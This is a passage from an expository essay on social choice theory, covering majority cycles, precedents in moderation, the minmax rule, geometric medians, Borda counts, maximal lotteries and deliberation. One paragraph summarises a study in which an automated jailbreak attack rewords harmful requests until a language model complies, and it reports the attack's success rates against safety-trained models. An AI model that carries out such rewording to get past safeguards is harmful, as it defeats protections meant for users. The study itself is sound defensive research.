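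Thirty-five participants from three Reddit communities decided whether to keep or remove comments. Another 60 people, recruited online, rated the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5. Chen and Zhang counted a decision about a comment as accurate if it matched what the community's moderators had done, and a toxicity rating as accurate if it matched the average rating from an earlier group with similar experience of online abuse.

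| Group | Gain in accuracy from precedents, people | Gain, language model |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit: Games | 16.0 points | 32.9 points |
| Reddit: Coronavirus | 23.3 points | 23.9 points |
| Reddit: AmItheAsshole | 3.3 points (not significant) | 10.6 points (not significant) |
| Toxicity: had seen abuse but not been a target | 16.7 points | 23.6 points |
| Toxicity: had seen abuse and been a target | 19.1 points | 20.8 points |

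In the four groups with significant gains, the precedents helped only when they were binding. Participants also gave their own final decisions after reviewing the past cases, and these were not significantly more accurate than decisions based on guidelines. In the AmItheAsshole community, which judges people's behaviour in personal conflicts, however, precedents helped only when participants were free to depart from them.

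These gains are large, but the test favours precedents because it defines accuracy as agreement with past decisions, which are what the precedent condition supplies. If moderators often ignore their own guidelines, someone who follows them will score badly. The study therefore shows that past decisions convey a community's practice better than its written rules do, but not whether that practice is good. Some samples were also small. For example, the human result for the Coronavirus community rests on one batch of ten comments.

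More recent work has used cases to train models. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, trained two small open models to reason about safety before answering. One version of each model learned from reasoning based on detailed rules, and another from reasoning based on short rules and example cases. They then tested the models with an automated attack that rewords harmful requests until a model complies. Before this training, the attack succeeded against Llama 3 8B 44 per cent of the time. Training with detailed rules reduced this to 38 per cent, and training with short rules and cases reduced it to 30 per cent. For the other model, Deepthought-8B, the corresponding rates were 84, 80 and 79 per cent.

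The versions trained with cases also stayed more helpful on harmless requests than those trained with detailed rules. Jin and colleagues then added reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests with an explanation. The attack's success rate against Llama fell to 20 per cent, and the model refused slightly fewer harmless requests than it had originally.

However, the versions with cases also had shorter rules, so some of the benefit may come from dropping the long list. Putting cases in the prompt without any training raised the attack's success rate against Llama to 72 per cent, though detailed rules raised it further, to 78 per cent.

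Cases can also help people write better rules. *PolicyCraft* (2024) describes a system that students in two university classes used to draft course policies on AI by discussing concrete examples. *Botender* (2025) presents a system that generates test cases for online communities designing a chatbot. It looks for cases that reveal disagreement, because cases that divide the group or conflict with the rule as written are often the most useful for improving the rule.

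None of these AI studies tested whether a group's decisions would be stable under majority voting. Chen and Zhang measured agreement with past decisions, Jin and colleagues measured the behaviour of a single model, and He and colleagues measured how often models disagree. To test stability, researchers would let members propose changes to a decision, or to the whole collection of precedents, and check whether a majority kept replacing one version with another.

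Voting theory suggests that in such a test, an odd-numbered panel's votes on whether to keep each comment would be stable, like those of the three moderators. Chen and Zhang's toxicity ratings might not be, because their method picks the most common rating. If five relevant precedents have ratings of 1, 1, 3, 4 and 5, the method returns 1. If five people held those views and each preferred ratings closer to their own, three of them would vote to replace 1 with 3. Using the median rating would avoid this problem.

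### Which similarities count?

The main objection to reasoning from cases is that any two cases are alike in countless ways and different in countless others. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the example of a father who takes off his hat in church to show his son how to behave. The son cannot tell from the example alone whether it matters which hand he uses or where he puts the hat. Likewise, a precedent guides a panel only if its members already have some idea of which features of a case matter.

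Sunstein recognized this problem, and Caputo sets out two replies. First, general principles have the same problem, since people must also decide what they mean in each new case. The disagreement He and colleagues found among AI judges supports this. Second, people are often more confident about particular cases than about any theory, so their judgments of cases should come first. As they make these judgments fit together, the features that matter gradually become clear.

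The second reply explains how a group can improve its sense of relevance, but not how it first acquires one. The group has to notice some resemblance between two cases before it can ask whether its verdicts on them fit together. Sunstein later conceded that analogy needs some theory behind it. This weakens the case for relying on precedents alone, but a group can still use them to test and refine principles.

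Caputo sees the same weakness in Feng and colleagues' procedure, where legal experts decide which facts matter before the public rates any answers. This leaves out the perspectives of everyone who was not in the workshops. Caputo suggests letting people choose the principles, having a language model generate cases that test them, and looking for verdicts that people with different principles share, and also proposes public deliberation about which similarities should count. Nobody has yet tested this combination. It would still require an initial choice of features, because the model must vary some and leave others alone when it generates cases. In Chen and Zhang's experiment, part of that choice depended on retrieval software, which selected 15 past cases for their similar wording.

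## If every option can be beaten, how should one be picked?

A group without a core still has to choose a policy. Miller's uncovered set narrows the options but usually leaves several, all of which can be beaten, so the group needs another way to choose among them.

### The smallest defeat

The *minmax rule*, which Paul Simpson proposed in 1969 and Gerald Kramer in 1977, picks the option whose worst defeat is smallest. A Condorcet winner has no defeats, so the rule picks it whenever one exists.

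On the three-member hygiene panel, the rule does little to narrow the choice. The worst defeat for every policy in the triangle ABC is two votes to one, so they all tie. The rule is more useful when groups differ in size. Suppose the panel has nine members, with four at A, three at B and two at C, and is choosing among the three policies in the original cycle.

| Policy | Loses to | Votes |
|---|---|---|
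| (1, 1) | (4, 3) | 5 to 4 |
| (3, 0) | (1, 1) | 6 to 3 |
| (4, 3) | (3, 0) | 7 to 2 |

The minmax rule picks (1, 1). Two new members who ranked this policy first would make it a Condorcet winner, whereas (3, 0) would need four and (4, 3) six. Holliday and Pacuit (2023) note in *An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives* that a minmax winner always needs the fewest added supporters to become a Condorcet winner.

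If the nine members may propose any policy in the plane, the minmax rule picks A's ideal point. The other five members can outvote A's four to replace it, but every other policy loses to some rival by at least six votes to three. A's ideal point is also the only policy that would be in the core if a change needed six votes. In general, the minmax policies are those in the core when the required majority is just large enough for the core to contain any policy. The minmax rule finds them without giving the status quo any advantage. In a large population that meets Caplin and Nalebuff's conditions, they never lose by more than 64 per cent to 36.

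Kramer's *A Dynamical Model of Political Equilibrium* describes elections in which parties keep proposing whatever programme wins the most votes against their opponent's. Their programmes converge on the minmax policies, even though nobody is trying to apply the minmax rule.

A theorem by Holliday and Pacuit, in the style of May's theorem, also supports minmax. It keeps a weak version of May's conditions and adds two main ones. First, a winning option must still win if a new voter who ranks it first joins. Second, if an option would win without some rival and would beat that rival head-to-head, adding the rival must not make it lose to a third option. Instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices, violated the second condition in the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, and in Alaska's 2022 special election for Congress. With three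 options, any method that meets all these conditions and two more technical ones must choose a minmax winner.

With four options, the minmax rule can pick one that loses to every other option and that a majority of voters like least. Suppose nine councillors are choosing a use for the plot of land. Three share Dana's ranking of the library, the pool and the park, three share Eli's and three share Fay's. Each of these options loses to one of the others by six to three. Somebody now suggests a car park, which four councillors put first and five put last. It loses to each of the other options by five to four, so its worst defeat is the smallest and the minmax rule picks it.

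### Averages and distances

A group that knows its members' ideal points can choose a policy by distance instead of by vote. The average of the hygiene panel's ideal points, about (2.67, 2), minimizes the sum of the squared distances to them. The *geometric median*, which minimizes the sum of the unsquared distances, is about (2.39, 1.68).

*On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2021) describes the geometric median as the result of a tug-of-war in which every voter pulls the policy towards their ideal point equally hard. It lies where the pulls cancel out. The average can be described the same way, except that voters pull harder the further the policy is from their ideal point.

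Both rules compare people's losses, which majority voting never does. Minimizing total distance treats a unit of distance as the same loss for everyone, so moving the policy one unit closer to A makes up for moving it one unit further from B. Minimizing squared distance gives more weight to people who are already far from the policy. Moving the policy from 4 to 5 units away from a person adds 9 to that person's loss, while moving it from 0 to 1 adds 1.

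The choice between the average and the geometric median matters most when a group is divided. If 70 per cent of voters want one policy and 30 per cent want another, the average lies three-tenths of the way from the majority's policy to the minority's, while the geometric median is the majority's policy. The geometric median also agrees with majority voting when there is a Condorcet winner, because the pulls within each of Plott's pairs cancel out. The average can differ from the Condorcet winner, as it did for the school board's budget.

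A single voter can move the average anywhere in the plane by exaggerating on both dimensions, as B could with strictness alone. The statistician Francis Galton complained about this in 1907, in a paper on juries setting damages and committees granting money. Karl Pearson's biography, *Life and Letters of Francis Galton*, explains that Galton wanted each voter to have equal authority, and its chapter *Statistical Investigations* quotes his objection that an average gives "cranks" power "in proportion to their crankiness". Galton recommended the median because a majority would reject any other sum as too high or too low. This argument works for a sum of money but usually fails in a plane.

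The geometric median is much harder to exploit. *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location* (2020) explains that if B claims an ideal point ten times as far from the result in the same direction, the result does not move, because B's pull still has the same strength and direction. A minority of voters cannot move the result wherever they like, even if they act together.

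B can still gain a little by changing the direction of the pull. If B claims to want 0.36 million for inspectors instead of nothing, the result moves to about (2.49, 1.86), which is 3.97 units from B's true ideal point instead of 3.98. But El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that, in general, there is no upper limit on what a voter can gain. Gains are large when the other voters disagree almost entirely along one line. A strategic voter then does best to report a position closer to that line. If everyone does this, the group ignores every dimension except the most divisive one. El-Mhamdi and colleagues expect such strong incentives to be rare in practice, since the voter's ideal point must be in a very particular place.

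### The Borda count

The Borda count uses only voters' rankings. With three options, each voter gives two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their third. In the panel's cycle, from best to worst, A ranks the policies (1, 1), (3, 0), (4, 3), B ranks them (3, 0), (4, 3), (1, 1), and C ranks them (4, 3), (1, 1), (3, 0). Each policy gets one first place, one second and one third, so all three tie with three points.

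Suppose somebody adds a fourth policy, so that a first choice is now worth three points.

| Policy | Original list | With (2, 0) added | With (3, −1.5) added |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| (4, 3) | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| (3, 0) | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Added policy | | 4 | 3 |

Adding (2, 0) removes (3, 0) from the tie, although (2, 0) does not win and no member has changed their ranking of the other three policies. Worse, the last column shows that B could make (3, 0) win by proposing (3, −1.5). All three members prefer (3, 0) to (3, −1.5), so nobody would propose the latter in the hope of adopting it. But adding it gives (3, 0) an extra point from every member, while (4, 3) gains nothing from A or B, who rank both policies above it.

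The group might try to avoid this by putting every possible policy on the list. Because there are then infinitely many options, Feld and Grofman (1988), in *The Borda count in n-dimensional issue space*, measure the area covered by the policies a voter prefers to a given one instead of counting them. If a policy is a distance d from a voter's ideal point, the voter prefers everything inside a circle of radius d around that point, which has an area of πd². The Borda winner is the policy with the smallest total area across all voters, and so the smallest sum of squared distances to their ideal points. In a plane, it is therefore the average of the ideal points.

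The Borda count thus selects the average without comparing anyone's losses, but this requires assuming that equal areas contain equally many options. It also shares the average's faults. Feld and Grofman show that this point can be far from the centre of the yolk, because adding one voter close to the centre on one side and another far away on the other side moves the average a long way but hardly affects the yolk.

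On a line, the policies a voter prefers to one at distance d from their favorite form an interval of length 2d, so the Borda winner minimizes total distance and is the median. But the Borda winner too depends on which options are on the list. On the school board, the Borda winner among all budgets is 4 million. If a new law ruled out budgets below 2 million, the winner would become 8 million. The members who want 1, 3 and 4 million would dislike a budget of 8 million as much as before, but their dislike would count for less because fewer of the budgets they prefer to it would remain. Feld and Grofman conclude that a group should use the Borda count only when there is no doubt about which options belong on the list.

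### Maximal lotteries

When three options form a symmetrical cycle, any rule that names a single winner has to favour one of them for no good reason. A group can avoid this by choosing at random, but it must then decide what chance to give each option.

Kreweras in 1965 and Peter Fishburn in 1984 independently proposed picking an option by a lottery that extends the idea of a Condorcet winner. The *majority margin* of one option over another is the number of voters who prefer the first minus the number who prefer the second. The *expected margin* of one lottery over another is the average majority margin of an option drawn from the first over an option drawn from the second. A *maximal lottery* has an expected margin of at least zero over every other lottery, so no lottery beats it, just as no option beats a Condorcet winner.

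In the panel's cycle, each policy beats one of the other two by a margin of 1 and loses to the other by the same margin. Let p, q and r be the probabilities that a lottery picks (1, 1), (4, 3) and (3, 0). We only need to check this lottery against each single policy, because any other lottery is a mixture of the three.

- Against (1, 1), the expected margin is q − r, since (4, 3) beats (1, 1) and (3, 0) loses to it. So q must be at least r.
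- Against (4, 3), it is r − p, so r must be at least p.
- Against (3, 0), it is p − q, so p must be at least q.

All three conditions can hold only if the chances are equal, so each policy has a chance of one third. This is also the best way to play rock, paper, scissors. Maximal lotteries are the optimal strategies in a similar game, where two players each name a policy and the winner scores the majority margin. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that such a game has an optimal strategy, so a maximal lottery always exists. With an odd number of voters and no ties in their rankings, there is exactly one maximal lottery.

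In a three-way cycle, each option's chance of being picked is proportional to the margin between the other two. On the nine-member panel, the margins are 1, 3 and 5, so (1, 1) has a chance of 5/9, (4, 3) has 3/9 and (3, 0) has 1/9. Kreweras's original version doesn't depend on the size of the margins, so it would give each policy a chance of 1/3 here as well.

Adding (2, 0) or (3, −1.5) to the three-member panel's list changed the Borda count's result, but it does not change the maximal lottery. The original lottery has a positive expected margin against each of these options, so neither gets any probability.

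### What singles them out

Brandl, Brandt and Seedig proved in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) that maximal lotteries are the only rule that meets two conditions and some technical requirements, such as continuity.

The first condition, *population-consistency*, requires that if two separate electorates would each choose the same lottery, they also choose it when they vote together. The Borda count satisfies this condition, but no deterministic rule can both satisfy it and always pick the Condorcet winner.

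The second, *composition-consistency*, concerns options so similar that every voter ranks them next to each other. On the list that includes (3, −1.5), all three members rank it directly below (3, 0). Adding such a variant must not change the other options' chances. The variants must split the chance that one of them would have had alone, in the proportions that would apply if the group were choosing only between them. Since everyone prefers (3, 0) to (3, −1.5), (3, 0) keeps its full one-third chance. Without this condition, B could gain by filling the list with variations on a favourite policy.

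No rule can meet both conditions without using chance. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) extends the theorem from shares of an electorate to groups with a finite number of voters. It also shows that the theorem requires an unlimited number of possible options. If that number were fixed, other rules would meet the conditions too. A policy space has more than enough options, although each vote must still be on a finite list.

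A second argument for the same rule starts from Arrow's theorem. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017) allows mixtures of options and keeps Arrow's conditions on unanimity and on comparing options independently of others. It requires equal treatment of voters but drops the requirement that the group's preferences be transitive, so the group can prefer x to y and y to z without preferring x to z. Arrow's impossibility result then no longer holds, and exactly one rule meets the conditions. The mixture it selects is the maximal lottery. The group's preferences may still run in a cycle, but there is always a mixture that no other mixture beats.

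This result requires each person to prefer whichever of two lotteries over the options is more likely to give them the better option when they draw once from each. This comparison leaves out how much better one option is than another.

### Drawing balls from an urn

Calculating a maximal lottery normally requires everyone's rankings and a computer. Brandl and Brandt (2021), in *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making*, describe a way to approximate one with an urn full of balls, each labelled with an option:

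1. A randomly chosen voter draws two balls and picks the option they prefer, which becomes the decision for that round.
2. The voter relabels the losing ball with the winning option and puts both balls back.
3. Once in a while, somebody instead relabels a random ball with a random option, so that no option disappears for good.

Suppose most of the balls in the panel's urn are labelled (1, 1). Balls labelled (4, 3) win two-thirds of their contests against these, so they become more common. Balls labelled (3, 0) then start to replace the (4, 3) balls, and (1, 1) balls later replace those, so no policy can stay dominant. Brandl and Brandt prove that with enough balls and rare enough random relabelling, the share of rounds each option wins comes close to its chance in a maximal lottery, whatever the urn contained at the start.

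In one simulation, 900 voters had three options, one of them a Condorcet winner, and the urn held 50 balls. By round 177, only 160 voters had made a choice. From that round on, the Condorcet winner's label was on at least 90 per cent of the balls in all but three rounds. A cycle needs more rounds, and the simulation of one used 5,000 balls and 500,000 rounds.

Voters can join, leave or change their minds during the process, and nobody has to reveal a full ranking. A voter has no reason to misreport within a single round, but one who thinks ahead might pick a worse option now to change what is in the urn later. Individual rounds can also produce poor decisions, including Pareto-dominated ones, which a true maximal lottery never selects. The process therefore suits a group that repeatedly makes the same kind of decision, but not a one-off decision such as passing a law.

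### Should chance decide policy?

Brandl and colleagues accept that choosing a law or a president by lot would be highly controversial, though they point out that the ancient Athenians filled public offices by lot and regarded this as a mark of democracy. They also quote the political scientists Dan Felsenthal and Moshé Machover, who thought that nothing could be fairer than a maximal lottery but doubted whether the public would accept it.

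One reply is that chance would seldom play a part. A maximal lottery always picks the Condorcet winner if there is one, and there was one in nearly all the elections that Barbaro and Kurella studied. This is less reassuring for groups that choose from a policy space, which usually contains many options. In simulations that Brandl and colleagues cite, with 15 voters and spatial preferences, there was a Condorcet winner 98 per cent of the time with three options but only 59 per cent with 50. *Random dictatorship*, which draws one voter and adopts their first choice, leaves the result to chance whenever voters disagree about the best option, but nobody can gain by lying about their preferences.

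A more serious objection is that a lottery can be worse for everyone than a compromise. Averaging the panel's three policies gives (2.67, 1.33).

| Member | Average distance under the lottery | Distance to (2.67, 1.33) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.14 | 2.98 |
| B | 3.90 | 3.59 |
| C | 4.93 | 4.71 |

If members want the policy to be as close as possible on average, all three prefer the certain compromise to the lottery. The compromise also beats each of the three original policies by two votes to one. This does not contradict the theorems, because (2.67, 1.33) was not on the list. But a policy space nearly always contains a compromise between the options, and a group that can adopt it has little reason to use a lottery. Adding (2.67, 1.33) to the list would not end the problem, because other policies beat it.

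Lotteries are easier to defend when the options allow no compromise, as with a choice between a library and a swimming pool, or when the decision recurs. If colleagues vote every day on where to have lunch, a lottery lets each of them get their way some of the time. Repeated choices are also common in software, and *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) applies lotteries to AI systems.

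A group can also treat the lottery's chances as shares of something divisible. In an example from Brandl and Brandt's work on Arrow's theorem, 100 delegates have to choose among four national budgets, three of which form a majority cycle. The maximal lottery gives these three chances of 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3. Instead of drawing one at random, the delegates can blend the budgets in those proportions, which puts 25 per cent of the money into education, 26.7 per cent into transport, 30 per cent into health and 18.3 per cent into the military. This method assumes that delegates judge the blend as they would judge the lottery. Brandl and Brandt acknowledge that this assumption rules out ordinary views about spending, such as that each extra million for a department does less good than the last, or that money for one department is worth more if another is well funded.

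Finally, a lottery does not make its result stable. If the panel draws (1, 1), B and C still prefer (4, 3) and have the votes to adopt it. The panel must agree not to reopen the question after the draw, and B and C will be tempted to break that agreement. The minmax rule, the average and the Borda count have the same problem. The draw does add protection against whoever sets the order of the votes, because a fair draw from a fixed list has no order to set.

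## What if people disagree about which dimensions matter?

Every member of the hygiene panel treats one point of strictness as worth one million in spending. This makes distances easy to calculate, but members of a real panel might disagree about this trade-off, and some might not care about one of the dimensions at all.

Suppose two city councillors disagree about a plan to hire more inspectors. There are three things they might disagree about:

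- Where the plan sits on a dimension. One thinks it would prevent many cases of food poisoning, and the other thinks it would prevent few.
- The best position on a dimension. They agree about how strict the plan is, but one wants strict enforcement and the other wants light enforcement.
- The *dimension weights*, meaning how much each dimension matters relative to the others. Both want less food poisoning and lower costs, and they agree on what the plan would do to each, but one cares more about the costs.

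Evidence can settle the first disagreement but not necessarily the other two. People can also mistake one kind for another. In an example from Sahrani (2025), *Modelling Meta-Agreement through Deliberation*, a vote between nuclear and solar power seems to be about how to weigh cost against a reliable supply, but if some voters believe that nuclear power is dangerous, the disagreement is about whether it is.

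### A cycle from weights alone

Majority cycles can arise even when people disagree only about weights. Suppose Mara, Nils and Omar compare three hygiene plans. They agree on how each plan scores on three criteria and that higher scores are better.

| Plan | Safety | Low cost | Fairness to small restaurants |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Q | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| R | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Mara cares only about safety, Nils only about cost and Omar only about fairness. Mara and Omar prefer P to Q, Mara and Nils prefer Q to R, and Nils and Omar prefer R to P. This cycle would remain even if each gave 34 per cent of the weight to their favourite criterion and 33 per cent to each of the others, because each person's ranking of the plans would stay the same.

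Such a cycle cannot occur with only two criteria. Suppose the three people care only about safety and low cost, and they give three new plans scores out of 10. The strict plan scores 9 for safety and 1 for low cost, the middle plan scores 6 for both, and the cheap plan scores 1 for safety and 9 for low cost. Each person's overall score for a plan is a weighted sum of its two scores.

| Person | Weight on safety | Strict plan | Middle plan | Cheap plan |
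|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nils | 0.2 | 2.6 | 6.0 | 7.4 |
| Omar | 0.6 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| Mara | 0.9 | 8.2 | 6.0 | 1.8 |

The middle plan beats both others, and the strict plan beats the cheap one. This is Omar's ranking, and Omar has the median weight.

The same thing happens with any list of plans and any odd number of people. If w is a person's weight on safety, the difference between their overall scores for two plans is w times the difference in safety scores plus (1 − w) times the difference in cost scores. This changes at a constant rate as w rises, so it can switch from favouring one plan to favouring the other at most once. People with weights above the switching point vote for one plan, and people with weights below it vote for the other. The switching point between the strict and cheap plans, for example, is 0.5. The person with the median weight is always in the majority, so the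 group's ranking matches that person's and has no cycles.

Votes on the hygiene panel cycle even with only two dimensions, because its members want different positions on them. When people differ only in their weights, whether votes can cycle depends on how many of the weights can vary independently. Two weights that add up to 1 can vary only along a line. Three can vary over a triangle, and each vote splits that triangle with a straight line, just as votes on the panel split the policy plane. There may then be no one at the median in every direction, so cycles become possible again.

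### Weights and distances

When people also have different ideal points, we can add weights to the distance formula. A person's weighted distance from their ideal point (a, b) to a policy (x, y) is √(u(x − a)² + v(y − b)²), where u and v are the weights that person puts on strictness and spending. Policies that a person likes equally then form an ellipse around their ideal point instead of a circle.

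The weights a member chooses can change the result of a vote. The panel replaced (4, 2) with (2, 3) because A and C supported the change. Suppose A now sets u at 1 and v at 4, so that each million counts as much as two points of strictness. The change would then move the policy from 5.66 to 6.32 units away from A's ideal, so A votes against it and it fails.

If all members share the same weights, the weights don't affect stability, because stretching the graph turns everyone's ellipses into circles and the theorems for Euclidean preferences still apply. But if members have different weights, no single stretch turns everyone's ellipses into circles, and a stable arrangement can become unstable. The five-member panel that met Plott's condition had ideal points at (3, 2), (0, 0), (6, 4), (6, 0) and (0, 4), and (3, 2) was unbeaten. If the member at (0, 0) adopts A's new weights, a proposal to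 move to (3.1, 1.9) wins three votes to two, although nobody's ideal point has changed.

The type of distance matters too. *City-block distance* adds up the differences on each dimension, like the distance a taxi drives on a grid of streets, so the policy (1, 1) is two units from A's ideal point at (0, 0) instead of 1.41 in a straight line. *Spatial Models, Cognitive Metrics, and Majority Rule Equilibria* (Humphreys and Laver, 2009) shows that if people judge policies this way, the combination of medians can be unbeaten in any number of dimensions, and gives the exact conditions for this.

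In two dimensions, when an odd number of members have city-block preferences and weight both dimensions equally, no proposal can beat the policy that combines median strictness with median spending. Suppose a proposal moves away from the medians and changes strictness by at least as much as spending. A majority of members want the median strictness or a level on the other side of it from the proposal. They lose the full change in strictness and cannot gain more than that on spending, so they have no reason to support the proposal. If spending changes by more, the same argument applies with the dimensions swapped.

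On the hygiene panel, (2, 0) is therefore unbeaten. Under Euclidean preferences, A and C would both gain by moving from there to (1, 1), because A barely minds the first million of spending and C barely minds the first point of lost strictness. With city-block distance, the first unit matters as much as any other, so neither of them gains from the move.

| Member | Euclidean distance, (2, 0) → (1, 1) | City-block distance | City-block distance with different weights |
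|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 → 1.41 | 2 → 2 | 4 → 3 |
| B | 4 → 5.10 | 4 → 6 | 4 → 6 |
| C | 6 → 5.10 | 6 → 6 | 12 → 11 |

In the last column, A counts strictness double and C counts spending double. Both now gain from the trade, and (2, 0) loses again. City-block distance thus protects a panel from instability only if its members weight the dimensions similarly.

Three dimensions can also bring the instability back. Suppose five members are deciding on three projects. Two members want none of them, and each of the other three wants a different pair. Only two members want any given project, so the median position on each project is not to do it. But a proposal to do all three passes by three votes to two, because it is one project away from what each supporter wants, while doing none is two away.

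Humphreys and Laver argue that city-block preferences fit research on human perception better than Euclidean ones do. If they are right, majorities are more stable on two-dimensional policies than the standard theorems suggest. However, this stability depends on being able to propose any policy. If the panel must choose among (1, 1), (4, 3) and (3, 0), its original cycle remains under city-block distance. The cycle ends only when somebody adds (2, 0), which beats all three.

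Short lists can produce cycles under many other distance measures too. Zeitlin and Coupette (2025), in *Real Preferences under Arbitrary Norms*, study a family of measures that includes Euclidean and city-block distance. They prove that any set of rankings of three options, including a cycle, fits in a plane under every measure in the family. With m options, m − 1 dimensions are always enough to fit any set of rankings.

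### Combining weights, or doing without them

The group can handle these disagreements by scoring the plans with the average of everyone's weights. Because the overall scores are weighted sums, this is equivalent to averaging everyone's overall scores. The group needs to know each person's weights and agree on how to score the plans. Averaging always gives a consistent ranking, but it may overrule a majority. For Mara, Nils and Omar's first three plans, the average weights are equal and every plan scores 2, so the plans tie, whereas majority voting produces a cycle.

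Averages can mislead in two ways. First, the effect of a weight depends on the scale used for scoring. If the three scored safety out of 30 instead of 3 and kept the same weights, safety would decide almost everything. Second, people can exaggerate their weights, just as they can exaggerate their ideal points. With two criteria, the group can avoid this by using the median weight.

A group could instead rank the dimensions by importance and use each one only to break ties on those above it. It would then need no exact weights, but if safety ranked first, a tiny gain in safety would justify any loss on the other dimensions. Lorenz and Neumann (2018), in *Opinion Dynamics and Collective Decisions*, point out that this approach does not suit budgets in which no item takes priority over the others.

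People can also vote on overall verdicts without discussing dimensions or weights, as the moderators did when deciding which posts to remove. This requires the least information, but it hides why people agree. Suppose the city proposes to publish restaurants' hygiene scores. One councillor votes for the plan because she expects it to close more restaurants. Another votes for it because he expects it to help restaurants improve, so that fewer close. One of them must be wrong about the plan's effect and would oppose it if they knew.

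Mongin called such agreement *spurious unanimity*. Economists usually treat unanimous support as the strongest reason to adopt a policy, but here the support exists only because a disagreement about facts cancels a disagreement about goals. Agreement for different reasons is not always spurious. If one councillor supports publication to inform diners and another to reward clean restaurants, both can be right. A group has to ask for people's reasons as well as their votes to tell these cases apart.

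Where policies can differ from place to place, groups can decide separately. If Mara, Nils and Omar represented three districts, each district could adopt the plan that scores 3 on the criterion it cares about most, and no one would have to compare weights across districts. But a district's policy can affect people who have no vote there, such as residents of a strict district who eat in a lax one. Residents within each district may also disagree about weights as much as the whole city does.

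### Can discussion produce a shared dimension?

People may also come to share a dimension by talking to one another. Dryzek and List (2003), in *Social choice theory and deliberative democracy*, argue that discussion can create the conditions for meaningful majority decisions. People need not agree on the best policy, as long as they agree on which dimension is at issue. List calls this shared understanding of the issue *meta-agreement*.

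The argument has three steps. Discussion first leads people to see the choice in terms of one dimension, then to agree on where each option lies on it, and finally to form single-peaked preferences along it, so Black's theorem rules out cycles. In a discussion of electricity, for example, people might learn that coal is cheap but dirty, gas is cleaner but more expensive, and wind is cleaner and more expensive still. They can then order the three options along this trade-off between cost and cleanliness, even if they disagree about which to choose.

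*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) tested this idea with data from nine Deliberative Polls. In these events, a random sample of the public answers a questionnaire, receives balanced briefing materials and spends a weekend discussing an issue. Participants meet in randomly assigned small groups with trained moderators, question panels of experts and policymakers, and then answer the same questionnaire again.

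Participants in the polls ranked three to five options on each of 13 issues. For each issue, List and colleagues found the left-to-right order of the options that made the largest share of participants' rankings single-peaked. That share rose by an average of 10 percentage points between the two questionnaires.

| How prominent the issue already was | Issues | Average change in the share |
|---|---|---|
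| Low (such as electricity policy in Texas) | 7 | +14.1 points |
| Moderate (the goals of electricity policy) | 3 | +11.6 points |
| High (such as the future of the British monarchy) | 3 | −0.6 points |

Agreement about the best option rose on only four of the 13 issues and fell slightly on average, by List and colleagues' measure. The clearest example comes from New Haven, Connecticut, where participants considered four options for sharing some property tax revenue among nearby towns, ranging from full local control to compulsory sharing. The share of single-peaked rankings rose from 52 to 80 per cent, but first choices remained about as divided as before.

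The improvement was larger among participants who knew more at the end. On the ten issues with enough factual questions to measure this, the share rose by an average of 14.7 points among the better-informed participants and 5.2 points among the others. On the three most prominent issues, it rose by 8.1 points among the better-informed and fell by 10.6 among the others. This suggests that learning helps, though people who know more may also differ in other ways.

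On all 13 issues, some option was already unbeaten before the weekend, so the polls did not show discussion ending any cycle for first place. Discussion changed which option was unbeaten on eight of the issues. The rise in single-peaked rankings makes cycles less likely, but cycles were probably already rare with three to five options.

The New Haven poll also included an experiment. In *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues wanted to separate the effect of the weekend's discussions from that of reading the briefing materials or talking to family beforehand. They randomly assigned 16 small groups, 132 people in total, to discuss either tax sharing or the future of the local airport first. Everyone answered the questionnaire before the weekend, after the first discussion and at the end.

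| Groups | Change in single-peaked rankings on tax sharing by the second questionnaire | Change from the second to the third |
|---|---|---|
| Tax sharing first | +21 points | −2 points |
| Airport first | +7 points | +21 points |

In each set of groups, most of the increase came while they were discussing tax sharing, which is good evidence that the discussion itself mattered. On the airport, the share rose only from 77 to 81 per cent over the whole event, and the order of discussion made little difference. Farrar and colleagues suggest that people had already thought about the airport, since the main local newspaper had run 74 articles on its expansion in the previous year and mentioned tax sharing only seven times.

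Discussion may not always have this effect. In computer simulations, Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, found that when participants are strongly biased towards their own opinions, discussion tends to create inconsistent group preferences instead of removing them. Sahrani reproduced some of their results, then built a model in which people discuss both where candidates stand and what they themselves want, and found that discussion reduced cycles. Sahrani also compared the model with data from America in One Room, a US Deliberative Poll. The model predicted changes of opinion better when it based people's influence on their self-confidence rather than their knowledge, so well-informed participants will not necessarily persuade the others.

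### What sharing a dimension requires

The philosophers Ottonelli and Porello (2012), in *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement*, argue that meta-agreement requires much more than it seems to, since agreeing on a topic is not enough. They build on two counterexamples from Jonathan Aldred. In the first, people agree that hair colour is what matters, but colours have no natural order. In the second, they agree on hair length, but someone who likes both very short and very long hair will not have single-peaked preferences.

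According to Ottonelli and Porello, people can disagree along a shared dimension only if they agree on two opposing values. If everyone cared only about productivity, for instance, and agreed on how productive each policy was, they would all rank the policies identically. To disagree along a single dimension, they also need a rival value such as fairness, and they must believe that a more productive policy is always less fair. Otherwise, productivity and fairness would be two different dimensions.

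They must also agree about what each policy would do. Much political disagreement is about these effects. Most people want a healthy economy, for example, but disagree about which policies would produce one. People may also use words like "equality" in different senses. Ottonelli and Porello point out that feminists and liberals of many kinds have supported gender quotas in the name of equality while having very different ideas of an equal society. These groups agree on a policy without sharing a dimension, which suggests that full agreement can sometimes be easier to reach than meta-agreement.

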